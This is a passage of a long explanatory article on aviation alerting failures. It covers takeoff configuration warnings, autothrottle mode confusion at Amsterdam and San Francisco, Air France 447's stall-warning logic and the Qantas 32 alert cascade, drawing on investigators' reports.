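A working warning does not guarantee the right response. On 31 August 1999, the pilots of LAPA flight 3142, a Boeing 737, began their takeoff from Buenos Aires without extending the flaps. The warning horn sounded, but they continued the takeoff. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and 65 people died, two of them on the ground. The alerting system had worked, so a test or fail light would not have helped.

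The pilots of Helios Airways flight 522 mistook a cabin pressure warning for a takeoff configuration warning. Their Boeing 737 left Larnaca on 14 August 2005 with its pressurisation control set to manual, and the cabin did not pressurise as the aircraft climbed. The warning horn worked, but the 737 used the same horn for both warnings. The takeoff warning is inactive in the air, so in flight the horn could only mean a loss of cabin pressure. Lack of oxygen then left the pilots unable to act. The aircraft flew on under autopilot until it ran out of fuel, and all 121 people on board died.

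### How to tell a dead warning from a quiet one

A test has the advantage of covering the whole chain from switch to horn. At the gate, with the flaps still up, a pilot can push the throttles forward and listen. How much this helps depends on how often crews do it. Suppose that the warning breaks down about once in 10,000 flights and stays broken until the next test. On average, it will then have been dead for half the time between tests:

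share of flights with a dead warning ≈ chance of failure per flight × flights between tests ÷ 2

With six flights a day and one test each morning, the warning is broken on about three flights in 10,000. If mechanics test it only every 2,000 flights, it is broken on nearly one flight in ten. If crews forget the flaps on one takeoff in 100,000, testing daily instead of every 2,000 flights reduces the chance of forgotten flaps and a broken warning on the same flight from about one in a million to one in 330 million.

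These figures are invented, and multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the failures are unrelated. At Madrid, the failures may have been related. If the relay was to blame, its fault both silenced the warning and overheated the probe. The overheated probe then led to the delay and interruptions during which the crew failed to set the flaps.

A monitor can catch a fault that develops after the test if it checks for that kind of fault. The monitor on the Detroit aircraft checked about 80% of the box's internal components but did not treat a loss of incoming power as a fault. Monitoring the power would not have exposed the faulty throttle switch at Dallas. To detect a stuck ground relay, a monitor would need independent evidence that the aircraft was on the ground. The MD-82 already had a similar check for its engines' idle settings. If one side's circuit registered flight and the other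 registered ground, a light came on in the electronics bay, where the pilots couldn't see it.

The result also has to reach the crew through a failure flag (a light or message showing that the warning is unavailable). The flag adds another alert to the cockpit, and a faulty monitor could trigger it falsely. These drawbacks are small for a takeoff warning, because the crew can receive the message at the gate, where they have time to investigate.

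### Is the checklist the main defence?

All three crews would have taken off safely if they had followed their checklists, even with the warning silent. According to an NTSB insider's article for the Flight Safety Foundation (1989), the board found that the probable cause of the Detroit crash was the crew's failure to do the taxi checklist, and that the loss of power to the warning contributed. A checklist also catches the mistake before the aircraft starts its takeoff roll.

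Misconfigured takeoffs could become significantly rarer if more airlines had crews configure the aircraft before taxiing, according to TOMC JSAIT, an airline safety team in the United States. The team compared the rates of misconfigured takeoffs in flight data with each airline's rules on when to set the controls. Setting the flaps before taxiing would keep the task away from the distractions of taxiing, but Spanair's crew missed this step before their aircraft had moved.

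But a checklist can also fail without any sign. The NTSB noted that nothing on Northwest's printed card showed whether the crew had done a list or skipped it. At the Delta hearing, the first officer and the flight engineer recalled crew members answering the flap check with what they expected to see, as the first officer at Madrid seems to have done with "eleven". The crew at Detroit missed the flap check even though the captain had a reputation for following procedures strictly.

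The FAA engineer's argument was therefore circular. The engineer considered the takeoff warning non-essential because the crew would check the flaps, but the warning is needed only when the crew has not checked them.

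## Why were crews not warned in time that the autothrottle had stopped holding speed?

An autothrottle moves an airliner's throttle levers so that the pilots don't have to keep adjusting the engines. On approaches to Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013, the autothrottle stopped holding the speed the crew had selected, and the engines stayed at idle. Neither crew got an alert about the change, which appeared only as a small text label on a screen. There is no sign that any of the six pilots in the two cockpits noticed it. The low-speed alerts came later, when the planes had little height left.

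### A word at the top of the screen

An autothrottle works in one of several modes. *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (Dutch Safety Board, 2010) describes them for the 737-800. In cruise and on approach, the autothrottle varies the thrust to hold a selected speed. In a climb, it sets a fixed thrust and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. Just before touchdown, in a mode called "retard flare", it brings the thrust levers back to idle so that the aircraft slows and settles onto the runway. Pilots need to know which mode is active because in some modes the autothrottle does not control speed.

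Crews learn the autothrottle's mode from a row of labels at the top of the display that also shows speed and altitude. The left label reads "MCP SPD" when the autothrottle is holding the selected speed and "RETARD" when it is closing the throttles for landing. When the mode changes, the label changes without any sound.

Crews request most mode changes themselves, which is a good reason not to attach an alert to each one. But the labels that show the mode are easy to miss, and the Dutch Safety Board cites several studies showing that pilots do not actively look at them. Some airlines have pilots read each change aloud. Turkish Airlines' manual required this, but some of the airline's 737 pilots only checked the label silently, which was the procedure in Boeing's manual.

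### Turkish Airlines 1951: an altimeter reading of minus eight feet

Turkish Airlines flight 1951 was approaching Amsterdam from Istanbul on 25 February 2009. The first officer was flying under the captain's instruction, and a third pilot was observing.

The 737-800 has two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a reflected radio signal. On the approach, the left one read −8 feet, and its computer marked at least some of the negative readings as valid. If it had marked them as failed, the autothrottle would have switched to the right altimeter and a red flag would have appeared on the captain's display. Investigators never found the cause of the false reading.

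The faulty left-hand radio altimeter first caused a series of false landing gear warnings. This warning sounds when an aircraft is about to land with its wheels up, but it went off at more than 8,000 feet. The captain remarked "radio altimeter", and the observing pilot later mentioned a radio altimeter failure, which the captain confirmed. So the crew knew which sensor was faulty, but they had no way of knowing what depended on it. The first officer's autopilot used the right-hand altimeter, which worked, and nothing in Boeing's documentation suggested to pilots that the autothrottle used the left-hand one. The autothrottle used it whichever pilot was flying, because the original 737 design gave priority to the captain's side.

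Air traffic control had lined the aircraft up with the runway slightly above the glide path, the radio beam that aircraft follow down to land. To reach the beam, the crew descended from 2,000 feet more steeply than usual. The aircraft was then no longer holding a selected altitude, which met the last condition for the autothrottle's landing mode. The flaps were already out and the left altimeter read less than 27 feet, so the autothrottle closed the throttles.

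| Seconds after leaving 2,000 feet | What the crew could have noticed |
|---|---|
| 2 | The label changes from "MCP SPD" to "RETARD" |
| About 60 | Thrust stays at idle after the crew selects landing flaps, when it should rise |
| About 75 | Speed drops below the selected 144 knots, at 750 feet |
| About 85 | The nose rises above its usual angle for an approach |
| About 90 | The box around the speed figure turns amber and flashes |
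| 100 | The stick shaker starts, at 460 feet |

For the first minute or so of this descent, the pilots wanted idle thrust because they needed to lose height and speed. After that, the sign of trouble was that the thrust did not rise, and the Dutch Safety Board considers such an absence of change very difficult to notice. The autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the beam as the speed fell.

The crew were also behind with their tasks. They were reading the landing checklist while the observing pilot passed a message to the cabin. They spent about nine seconds moving the lever that sets the spoilers to rise after touchdown, because an amber light and a green light had come on together. The faulty altimeter had also caused the amber light, so the fault that caused the loss of speed also drew the crew's attention away from that loss.

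When the stick shaker started, the first officer began pushing the throttles forward almost at once. The captain then took control, and the autothrottle, still in its landing mode, pulled the levers back to idle. Nobody selected full thrust until nine seconds after the stick shaker began. By then the aircraft had stalled at 400 to 450 feet, and recovering from a full stall takes about 500 to 800 feet of altitude. Nine of the 135 people on board died. In simulator tests, immediate full thrust saved the aircraft, so the stick shaker came early enough for a prompt and complete response, but not early enough for a crew to discover that the autothrottle would undo their first attempt.

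### Asiana 214: an autothrottle on hold

Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, approached San Francisco in good visibility on 6 July 2013 with no faulty sensors. The pilot flying was a captain training on the 777, supervised by a pilot making a first flight as an instructor. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) explains how the autothrottle stopped controlling the speed.

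The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected a mode called "flight level change speed" to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft towards the altitude selected on the autopilot panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles to idle, which put the autothrottle into "HOLD", a mode in which it does not control speed. With the autopilot also off, only the pilots could control the speed, but none of the three saw the mode label change. The pilot flying had not called out the selection of "flight level change speed", and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps at the time.

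777 pilots knew this sequence well enough to nickname it the "FLCH trap", according to AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014). Part of the trap is that the autothrottle can normally "wake up" and add thrust when the speed gets too low, but not in HOLD. AOPA reports that the pilot was "astonished" that the system had let the speed fall so far. The crew also nearly restored speed control by accident. They switched off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, but not at the same time. The NTSB found that if both had been off together, the autothrottle would have returned to holding 137 knots.

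At 500 feet, the speed was the correct 137 knots, so a glance at the number alone would have been reassuring. But it was falling quickly, the engines were at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700. A low-speed alert sounded 11 seconds before the aircraft struck the seawall in front of the runway, according to the Los Angeles Times (2014). By the NTSB chairman's timings, reported in Flying's *Asiana 214 Crash*, a pilot mentioned the low speed seven seconds before impact, the stick shaker started about four seconds before impact, and a pilot called to abandon the landing with one and a half seconds left. Three of the 307 people on board died.

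### Why the alert came too late

The 777's low-speed alert was meant to prevent stalls in cruise. At 35,000 feet, a pilot who hears it can lower the nose and exchange height for speed. Near the ground there is no height to spare. The exchange rate comes from adding the two forms of energy together, with speed expressed as the height it is worth:

energy height = height + speed² ÷ (2 × gravity)

At Amsterdam, the aircraft slowed from 144 to 107 knots, losing energy equivalent to about 410 feet of height. The stick shaker started at 460 feet, so diving to regain that speed would have brought the aircraft almost to the ground. Only the engines could replace the lost energy, and they took almost four seconds to reach full thrust after a pilot selected it.

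*Response Timing*, a NASA paper by Haworth, Feary and Mumaw prepared for a group advising the FAA, explains how to calculate when an alert must sound. The designer adds up the time needed for the system to produce the alert, the crew to recognise it and act, the engines to respond, and the aircraft to change its path. If the total is longer than the time available, the alert is little better than none. The paper recommends allowing enough time for slower crews, at the 95th percentile of response time, because an allowance based on the average would be too short for roughly half of crews.

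An alert that depends on speed alone cannot meet this test at every height. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to have experts develop requirements for a "context-dependent" low-energy alert. Its threshold would depend on speed, height and the engines' response time, so the alert would sound earlier when an aircraft was both slow and close to the ground.

### Pilot monitoring or design?

The speed was displayed throughout both approaches, and watching it is a basic duty of both pilots. Both crews also continued approaches that their airlines' rules required them to abandon. At 1,000 feet, the Turkish Airlines crew had not finished the checklist or set the landing flaps, the engines were at idle, and the aircraft was still more than 20 knots too fast. Going around then would have prevented the accident. At San Francisco, the descent rate and idle thrust at 500 feet also required a go-around.

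The NTSB's finding on the probable cause of the Asiana crash focused on the crew's handling and monitoring. It listed the complexity of the automation, and Boeing's inadequate description of it, as contributing factors. The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said, "Even in highly automated aircraft, the human must be the boss," as quoted in AIN's *Authorities Cite Approach Mismanagement Asiana Crash* (2014).

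Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed but argued that the design had misled them. The airline wanted an audible warning whenever the autothrottle changes to a setting that does not maintain speed. KQED reports that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem before the crash.

Boeing had also known about the 737's fault. In 2004 its safety board reviewed two flights on which negative altimeter readings had triggered the landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It decided this was not a safety problem, partly because it believed pilots had enough indications to step in. That was usually true, since other crews who encountered the fault landed safely, but Boeing had few reports to judge from. The Dutch Safety Board found false heights on the accident aircraft's recorders 148 times in ten months, and pilots had reported few of them. Two earlier crews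 of the same aircraft had seen the landing mode activate too soon and had not written it down, because the fault did not recur on the way home or could not be reproduced on the ground.

Good monitoring would have prevented both accidents, but a low-speed alert, like a takeoff warning, is needed when the crew has missed something. Three pilots in each cockpit overlooked the label, which is strong evidence that it could not work as an alert. The problem was not confined to Boeing. France's accident investigator, BEA, describes an Airbus A321 in which one pilot disengaged the automatic thrust by moving the levers to idle and the other did not realise.

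A warning like the one Asiana proposed would mostly be a nuisance if it sounded at every change to HOLD or RETARD, because HOLD can occur in a normal descent and RETARD in a normal landing. It would be more useful if it sounded only when the mode conflicted with other evidence, such as a landing mode at 2,000 feet, or when the aircraft was running short of energy.

### What changed afterwards

Boeing told 737 operators the facts of the Amsterdam accident within a week, but it declined to write a checklist for the fault. Boeing argued that a checklist has to start from a failure the crew can readily identify, and that this fault produced no alert or flag.

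From 2006, new 737s had software that partly fixed the problem. It compared the two altimeters and allowed the landing mode only if they agreed to within 20 feet. The software would not run on about 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, and no regulator had made it compulsory. In tests after the accident, it did not always prevent the autothrottle from entering landing mode when it should not have. Boeing said it would look into a similar comparison for the older autothrottles.

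The Dutch Safety Board also asked Boeing and the regulators to assess an audible low-speed warning and require it if it proved effective. After a turboprop had stalled near Buffalo, the NTSB called in 2010 for low-speed alerts with both sound and light on all commercial aircraft, a request recorded in the FAA's *Colgan Recommendations* (2022). Boeing's optional voice warning for the 737 dates from the same year. Airbus already had a low-energy alert, which the FAA's *Low Airspeed Alerting Task* (2022) lists among existing systems.

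A rule on low-speed alerts has taken longer. The Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group's *Low Energy Alerting* (2021), the advisers' response to the NTSB, notes that two earlier reports on these alerts, in 2011 and 2013, had led to no new operational requirements. The group unanimously proposed that new airliner designs have a "timely low energy alert" for landing, whether the pilots or the autopilot are flying. Manufacturers could combine the alert with a system that adds thrust automatically. They would have to check that ordinary winds, gusts and turbulence did not set it off too often, and they could not raise the landing speed just to gain time.

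In June 2026 the FAA proposed a broad update of its design standards for airliners, but the changes listed in AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* do not include a low-energy alert. The proposal would not require changes to aircraft already in service.

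## Why did Air France 447's stall warning stop during the stall?

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 and fell from about 38,000 feet into the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the wing was still stalled and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. It stopped because the computers had begun to classify the readings that showed the stall as invalid. When a pilot lowered the nose, which is the correct response to a stall, the computers classified the readings as valid again and the warning resumed.

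### From blocked probes to a stall

Airliners measure airspeed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked them as the aircraft crossed a line of tropical storm clouds at 35,000 feet. Such a blockage usually clears within a minute or two, but until then the displayed speed can be far too low. In one of the report's examples, an A330 flying at 272 knots registers only 97.

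The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. When the measured speeds stopped agreeing, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, computers prevent the pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall, even with the sidestick pulled all the way back. Alternate law has no such limit, so the crew depends on the stall warning.

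The copilot in the right-hand seat took over and pulled the nose up sharply. BEA considers startle a likely reason. The blocked probes had also made the altimeter reading drop by about 300 feet, which may have looked like a real descent. The aircraft climbed some 3,000 feet and lost speed. BEA's simulation showed that without pilot input, the aircraft's height would hardly have changed.

| Time (UTC) | Aircraft and crew | Stall warning |
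|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects | Silent |
| 02:10:10 to 02:10:13 | Nose rising | Two bursts, 1.3 seconds in all |
| 02:10:51 | Still climbing, at about 37,500 feet | Starts and keeps sounding |
| About 02:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree again, at 185 knots | Sounding |
| About 02:11:42 | Captain returns to the cockpit | Sounding |
| About 02:11:45 | Angle of attack above 40 degrees, at about 35,000 feet | Stops after 54 seconds |
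| About 02:12:17 | Pilot flying begins to lower the nose | Returns soon afterwards |
| 02:14:28 | Aircraft hits the sea | Has restarted ten times since 02:11:45 |

### The 60-knot rule

The A330's warning computer compares two numbers:

the warning sounds if highest valid angle of attack > threshold for the highest valid Mach number

The Mach number is the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. The threshold is constant up to about Mach 0.3 and then falls as the Mach number rises. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the threshold.

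The system checks that the angle-of-attack readings are valid before the computer compares them with the stall threshold. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the system declares all three readings invalid. The computer then has nothing to compare, so the warning cannot sound. The stated reason for the check is that the sensors need enough airflow to give a true reading. Without it, a sensor in slow-moving air, such as on a taxiing aircraft, could set off a false warning.

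Flight 447 was never flying that slowly. The ice had cleared by the time the continuous warning stopped, but the aircraft was now dropping steeply with its nose up. Air was reaching the forward-facing probes from well below, so they registered too little pressure. The last recorded values give an idea of the true speed. The aircraft was moving over the sea at 107 knots and descending at 10,912 feet per minute, which is about 108 knots. Ignoring wind, the combined speed was therefore:

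√(107² + 108²) ≈ 152 knots

In *AF 447 report out*, a discussion on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, one poster defended the rule by arguing that no airliner can fly below 60 knots. That fact also counts against the rule. If all the speed readings are below 60 knots at 35,000 feet, either the readings are wrong or something extreme is happening to the aircraft, and neither is a good reason to assume that the wing is not stalled. The check used speed to decide whether there was enough airflow, although altitude alone would have shown that the aircraft was not taxiing.

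Another poster suggested that the designers had preferred a warning that never worked below 60 knots to one that sometimes failed there. This would be a reasonable choice if pilots knew when the warning was unavailable. But BEA found that the crew's documentation did not describe how the warning worked, and the pilots heard the same thing whether it was unavailable or had found no stall:

| Angle-of-attack readings | What the crew hears |
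|---|---|
| Valid, all below the threshold | Nothing |
| Valid, at least one above the threshold | "Stall, stall" and a cricket sound |
| All invalid | Nothing |

The stall warning was silent both when there was no stall and when the reading was unknown. The self-test on the MD-82 that crashed at Detroit had a similar fault, treating a missing power supply as normal. The silence on flight 447 was more misleading because the warning had been sounding, so its end suggested that the danger had passed.

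Bad speed data had probably also cut the warning short at the start of the emergency, in a different way. The warning first sounded in two bursts totalling 1.3 seconds, but BEA calculated that it should have sounded for roughly four seconds more, in two further bursts. BEA thinks all three Mach readings had become abnormally low, so the computer applied a threshold meant for slow flight, about 10 degrees. The angle of attack was well below that but above the correct threshold for the aircraft's real speed.

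### What else the crew saw and heard

The pilots had little to help them judge whether the warning was right. The A330 did not display angle of attack. In alternate law, it normally marks the stall warning speed on the speed scale, but that marker had disappeared because the flight control computers had rejected the speed data. The master warning light came on too, but it does not identify the emergency, so the sound was the only alert that specifically indicated a stall.

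Another alert, called the C-chord, competed with that sound. It sounded as the aircraft climbed away from its selected altitude, for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the start of the continuous stall warning. At 02:10:47, one of the pilots pressed the lit master caution button, perhaps to stop the noise. Pressing the unlit master warning button next to it would have silenced the C-chord.

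ECAM did not identify the problem either. The flight control computers' check for several blocked probes had worked, but ECAM listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust and the change to alternate law. The messages also changed quickly as new ones took priority. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main risk.

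Both copilots noticed within about 15 seconds that the speeds were wrong, yet neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Nothing on ECAM directed them to it, so they had to recognise that it applied. They had practised it in a simulator a few months earlier, but in that exercise the speeds disagreed and no messages appeared. BEA suggests that the many messages on the real flight made a single fault look like a series of separate failures.

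The flight director's green steering bars conflicted with the stall warning. The bars disappeared when the computers could not find enough consistent speed data, and came back automatically when the data agreed again. They returned four seconds before the continuous warning began and stayed until about five seconds before it ended. For nearly all of that time they directed the pilot to hold a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, when the nose needed to come down. BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow them. Their disappearance and return may even have made them more credible, because a pilot could assume that the bars would appear only when they were correct.

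The stall also made the aircraft shake. On the A330, this buffet occurs only near a stall, but the copilots' training had also linked it with excessive speed. The pilot flying said, "I have the impression we have speed," moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. According to Flight Safety Foundation's summary, the crew probably didn't attempt a recovery because they either thought the stall warnings were spurious or mistook the buffet for a sign of overspeed.

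### How much did the silence matter?

The warning was sounding when the aircraft stalled, so its later silence cannot explain the stall. The warning was also correct, since BEA found that the angle of attack was above the threshold each time it sounded on this flight. All three speed displays were also working for about 40 of the 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning, and the pilot flying kept making nose-up inputs. They may not have registered the sound at all. Experiments show that people under heavy workload can fail to hear alarms.

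It may also have been too late to recover by the time the warning stopped. The angle of attack had passed 40 degrees, and valid readings stayed at 35 degrees or above for the rest of the flight. BEA writes that only a very determined crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have regained control. BEA could not test this in a simulation because its aircraft model was valid only within the limits explored in test flights. But the aircraft was still at about 35,000 feet, more than two and a half minutes from impact, so a correct diagnosis might still have helped.

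The captain was best placed to diagnose the problem, having not been caught up in the first minute and a half of the emergency. BEA believes the captain heard the stall warning on the way to the cockpit. The warning stopped about three seconds after the captain came in, then started and stopped repeatedly. The copilots said they had lost control and had tried everything. The captain had to work out what was wrong while the aircraft's nose was up, its engines were responding normally and its stall warning was mostly silent. BEA concluded that the warning's starts and stops made this harder.

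The warning was misleading for the pilot flying because it reversed the usual connection between an action and its result. Lowering the nose reduced the angle of attack and brought at least one measured speed back above 60 knots, which made the readings valid again, and the warning sounded because the wing was still stalled. Raising the nose again made the readings invalid and silenced the warning. A pilot who judged each sidestick movement by the warning would have learned to pull back, which kept the aircraft in the stall. On at least two occasions, the pilot flying did pull back in response to the returning warning, and it then stopped. The recorders cannot show whether the pilot was trying to silence it, and the same pilot had been pulling back long before this pattern began.

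Air France attached more importance to the warning's stopping than BEA did. In a statement quoted in Occupational Health & Safety's *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (2011), the airline said that the "misleading stopping and starting" of the warning had greatly contributed to the crew's difficulty in analysing the situation. The airline had an interest in an explanation that faulted the aircraft instead of its pilots' training. BEA's final list of reasons why the crew may not have acted on the warning includes the brief warnings at the start, which the crew could have taken for false alerts, but not the 60-knot cut-off.

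Those early bursts may have done more harm than the later silence. They came when the crew could still easily have returned the aircraft to level flight, and they sounded like a glitch. One copilot asked, "What is that?" BEA thinks the copilot probably recognised the warning but considered it irrelevant. BEA also examined 13 earlier cases in which A330s or the closely related A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The stall warning sounded in nine of them, and none of the aircraft left its safe range of flight. In interviews and reports covering 17 similar events, many crews said the warning had surprised them and tended to think it inconsistent with the situation.

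It was sometimes reasonable for these crews to stay calm, because a gust in turbulence at cruising height can briefly push the angle of attack over the threshold without endangering the flight. BEA accepts that such brief warnings may not need an immediate response and can damage trust in the warning. Yet some crews did act on it, and five descended deliberately after hearing it. The earlier cases therefore suggest that many crews might have dismissed the first bursts on flight 447, but they provide little evidence of how crews would respond to a warning that lasted 54 seconds.

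### What investigators asked for and what changed

BEA asked the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies Airbus aircraft, to require a review of how stall warnings work when measured speeds are very low, but it did not specify new warning logic. BEA noted that the warning might be useful at all times, since severe icing or other particles could also disrupt the speed readings.

In a second recommendation, BEA asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for cases where the computers' monitoring has detected a problem such as blocked probes. At the start of the emergency, the crew would then have seen a message about the common cause instead of having to guess it from a list of failed systems. BEA also wanted EASA to determine when a stall warning must have its own visual signal, and to have the flight director either disappear or give suitable guidance during a stall warning. In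 an earlier report on the accident, it had asked EASA and the FAA to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display.

The first changes concerned the probes and the crews' training. Air France had fitted a new probe model to the first of its aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off, and finished replacing the old model, which the accident aircraft carried, ten days after the crash. EASA then banned the old model from the A330 and A340 and allowed only one of each aircraft's three probes to be the same manufacturer's newer version. In 2010 it told crews to wait until the speeds had been consistent for 30 seconds before re-engaging the autopilot. Airbus recommended simulator sessions for pilots to fly by hand at high altitude and practise the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

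These steps made a loss of speed data less likely and prepared crews for it, but they did not change the 60-knot rule. Before the accident, Airbus had offered an optional back-up speed display that keeps the stall warning available at very low measured speeds. Air France's A330s did not have it, and even with it, the crew would have had to recognise the speed failure before activating the display.

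EASA does not have to adopt investigators' recommendations. In 2013 it closed 122 recommendations from all accidents and incidents, according to its *Annual Safety Recommendations Review 2013* (2014). It agreed with 34%, partly agreed with 42% but took other action on them, and declined to follow 22%.

The logic could be changed to keep an active stall warning sounding until a valid reading fell below the threshold. On flight 447, the warning would then have continued to the end, because every valid reading after 02:11:45 was above 35 degrees. Lowering the nose would no longer have appeared to cause the warning. But a warning set off by a brief gust could continue long after the danger had passed if the readings became invalid before one fell below the threshold. A persistent false stall warning is a serious hazard, as the 737 MAX accidents later showed.

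Another option is a message that the stall warning is unavailable. This would distinguish "unknown" from "no stall" without going beyond the available data, but it would add a line to an already crowded screen. It would also have understated the evidence on flight 447, where the last valid readings before the warning stopped showed a deep stall. A better design could continue the warning for a limited time after a clear stall reading, then display a message that the angle of attack can no longer be measured.

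## How did the crew of Qantas 32 cope with dozens of failure messages?

On 4 November 2010, one of the four engines on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst four minutes after takeoff from Singapore. Fragments damaged so many other systems that the crew spent more than half an hour working through the failures listed on the ECAM display. They landed an hour and three-quarters after the burst, and none of the 469 people on board reported an injury. The crew had five pilots, ample fuel and an aircraft that could still fly on autopilot, whereas the two pilots of an Air India A320 that briefly lost all three hydraulic systems in August 2026 had about nine seconds to respond.

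### How one engine damaged so much else

*In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA* (2013), the final report by Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB, traces the engine failure to a badly made oil pipe. The pipe cracked, the leaking oil caught fire, and the fire separated a turbine disc from its shaft. The disc sped up until it broke apart. One large fragment passed through the front of the left wing and a fuel tank, and a smaller one tore through the belly. Together, the fragments cut about 650 wires.

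Some back-up wires ran through the belly so that damage to the wing would not disable both sets, but the smaller fragment cut many of those too. So the crew could not shut down the neighbouring engine after landing, and firefighters eventually had to stop it with foam.

A cut wire can disable equipment or remove only the readings that show the equipment's condition. The A380's two left engines drive its green hydraulic system, and its two right engines drive the yellow one. The damage removed the readings of the green system's fluid level and pressure, as well as readings from the yellow system's pumps on engine 4, on the far side of the aircraft from the burst. Investigators later found that neither system had lost any fluid.

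The electrical faults spread furthest. The fragments cut the cable from engine 2's generator, and another generator should have taken over its busbar, a shared connection that feeds many systems. But a monitor detected leftover current, registered the dead generator as still connected and blocked the changeover. The loss of power disabled a unit that sent the aircraft's speed to the electrical system, and its output froze at "above 50 knots". After landing, the electrical system still registered the aircraft as flying and kept one of the back-up generators disconnected. When the crew shut down the engines, all but one of the cockpit screens went blank.

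### How ECAM puts failures in order

An alert cascade occurs when one failure sets off many alerts in a short time. ECAM handles a cascade using its fixed ranking of failures, and the crew must finish each procedure before starting the next, unless a more serious failure interrupts. Once the crew has dealt with every message, a status page lists the systems that no longer work and the limits that now apply.

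On Airbus types such as the A320, ECAM also separates a primary failure from its consequences. It boxes the name of the primary failure and marks the affected systems with an asterisk. This works for connections that engineers have built into the logic, such as a hydraulic failure that disables certain spoilers. On Qantas 32, a piece of metal damaged the fuel, brake and hydraulic systems along its path. No rule in the software could represent that connection, so ECAM presented many of the consequences of the burst as separate problems.

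The ATSB reconstructed the most likely order of events from recorded data and the crew's memories.

| Minutes after the first message | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | ECAM reports that the turbine in engine 2 is overheating; the disc bursts three seconds later |
| 1 | A fire warning for the same engine appears for two seconds |
| 9 to 11 | The crew open the engine and hydraulic pages to check a doubtful message about the yellow system |
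| 17 | The aircraft enters a holding pattern, and fuel procedures that the crew have already done reappear |
| 22 to 30 | The fuel page stays open for eight minutes |
| 36 | The crew finish the list and start on the status page |
| 87 | The aircraft leaves the holding pattern |
| 106 | The aircraft lands |

The report's main narrative gives about 50 minutes for the initial procedures, not 36. The longer figure may include some of the time the crew spent reviewing the status page.

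The crew recalled 17 kinds of message, and several kinds, such as fuel and brakes, included more than one message. Any larger total depends on how one counts repeats. Nearly all the first warnings cleared after about 20 seconds and came back half a minute later. Resetting the fuel computers brought back procedures that the crew had completed, and an advisory about low oil in the destroyed engine kept returning. The crew also could not see how many procedures remained, and Airbus has since added that count on the A350.

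The ranking helped by putting the overheating engine first and showing the crew one procedure at a time, with less urgent ones hidden. But it also let a brief fire warning interrupt the overheat procedure, which told the crew to watch the engine for 30 seconds, and when the warning disappeared, the 30 seconds started again. Airbus's training manual allowed crews to treat a message that disappears as no longer applicable. Yet the temperature near the detector kept rising after the warning stopped, and investigators found there had been a real fire. The crew used the extinguishers anyway, because the engine appeared badly damaged.

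### Messages the crew doubted

The message about the yellow hydraulic system puzzled the pilots because all the damage seemed to be on the other side. They wondered whether ECAM had failed. After some discussion, they decided this was unlikely and followed the procedure, disconnecting both pumps on engine 4. They had already shut down the green system in the same way.

Airbus told the ATSB that every message corresponded to an actual condition of the aircraft. Captain Richard de Crespigny believes that some fuel and hydraulic procedures were wrong because the computers could not distinguish a broken circuit from a reading of zero (*Technical Lessons from QF32*, QF32.aero, 2015). Both accounts can be true, because a lost pressure signal is a genuine fault, but a procedure written for lost pressure may be the wrong response to it.

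Following the hydraulic procedures left the aircraft without pressure in its green system. It therefore lost its outermost ailerons (the surfaces that roll it) and several more spoilers, and the crew had to lower the landing gear by gravity. The yellow system kept its normal pressure, but now only engine 3 was supplying it. The pilots still had good reason to comply, because the green fluid level appeared to be falling and they could not check this from the cockpit.

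They were more sceptical about fuel. The engine failure procedure had included a fuel transfer, but as the fuel messages multiplied, the crew decided not to move any more because they did not know which parts of the system were intact. The usual remedy for a heavier wing is to move fuel to the lighter side, but here the left side was losing fuel through holes in a tank, and about five tonnes leaked out before landing.

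Later analysis supports the crew's decision not to use the emergency procedure for bringing fuel forward from the tail. The procedure would have sent about half of that fuel into the punctured tank. In simulator tests after the accident, pilots kept control at every fuel imbalance they tried, and the effect on handling was minor.

The pilots missed one important alert among the others. Cabin crew could see the hole in the wing and the leaking fuel and tried to call the cockpit on the emergency line. The call sounded a horn and lit a lamp on the overhead panel, but the pilots mistook the horn for another ECAM alert and cancelled it, so they heard about the hole and the leak later than they could have.

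The cabin crew also faced a flood of alarms. *Presence of Mind* (Rosenkrans, 2013) reports that the cabin manager, Michael von Reth, had his crew assume that a reported problem was not happening unless they could see that it was real and significant. That rule suits a cabin, where people can walk over and look, but pilots cannot inspect a hydraulic pump in flight.

### Why it ended well

According to *QF32* (Shorrock, 2019), a flight like this one would normally have had three pilots. This one also had a check captain assessing de Crespigny and a more senior captain supervising the assessment. The five pilots had more than 72,000 flying hours between them.

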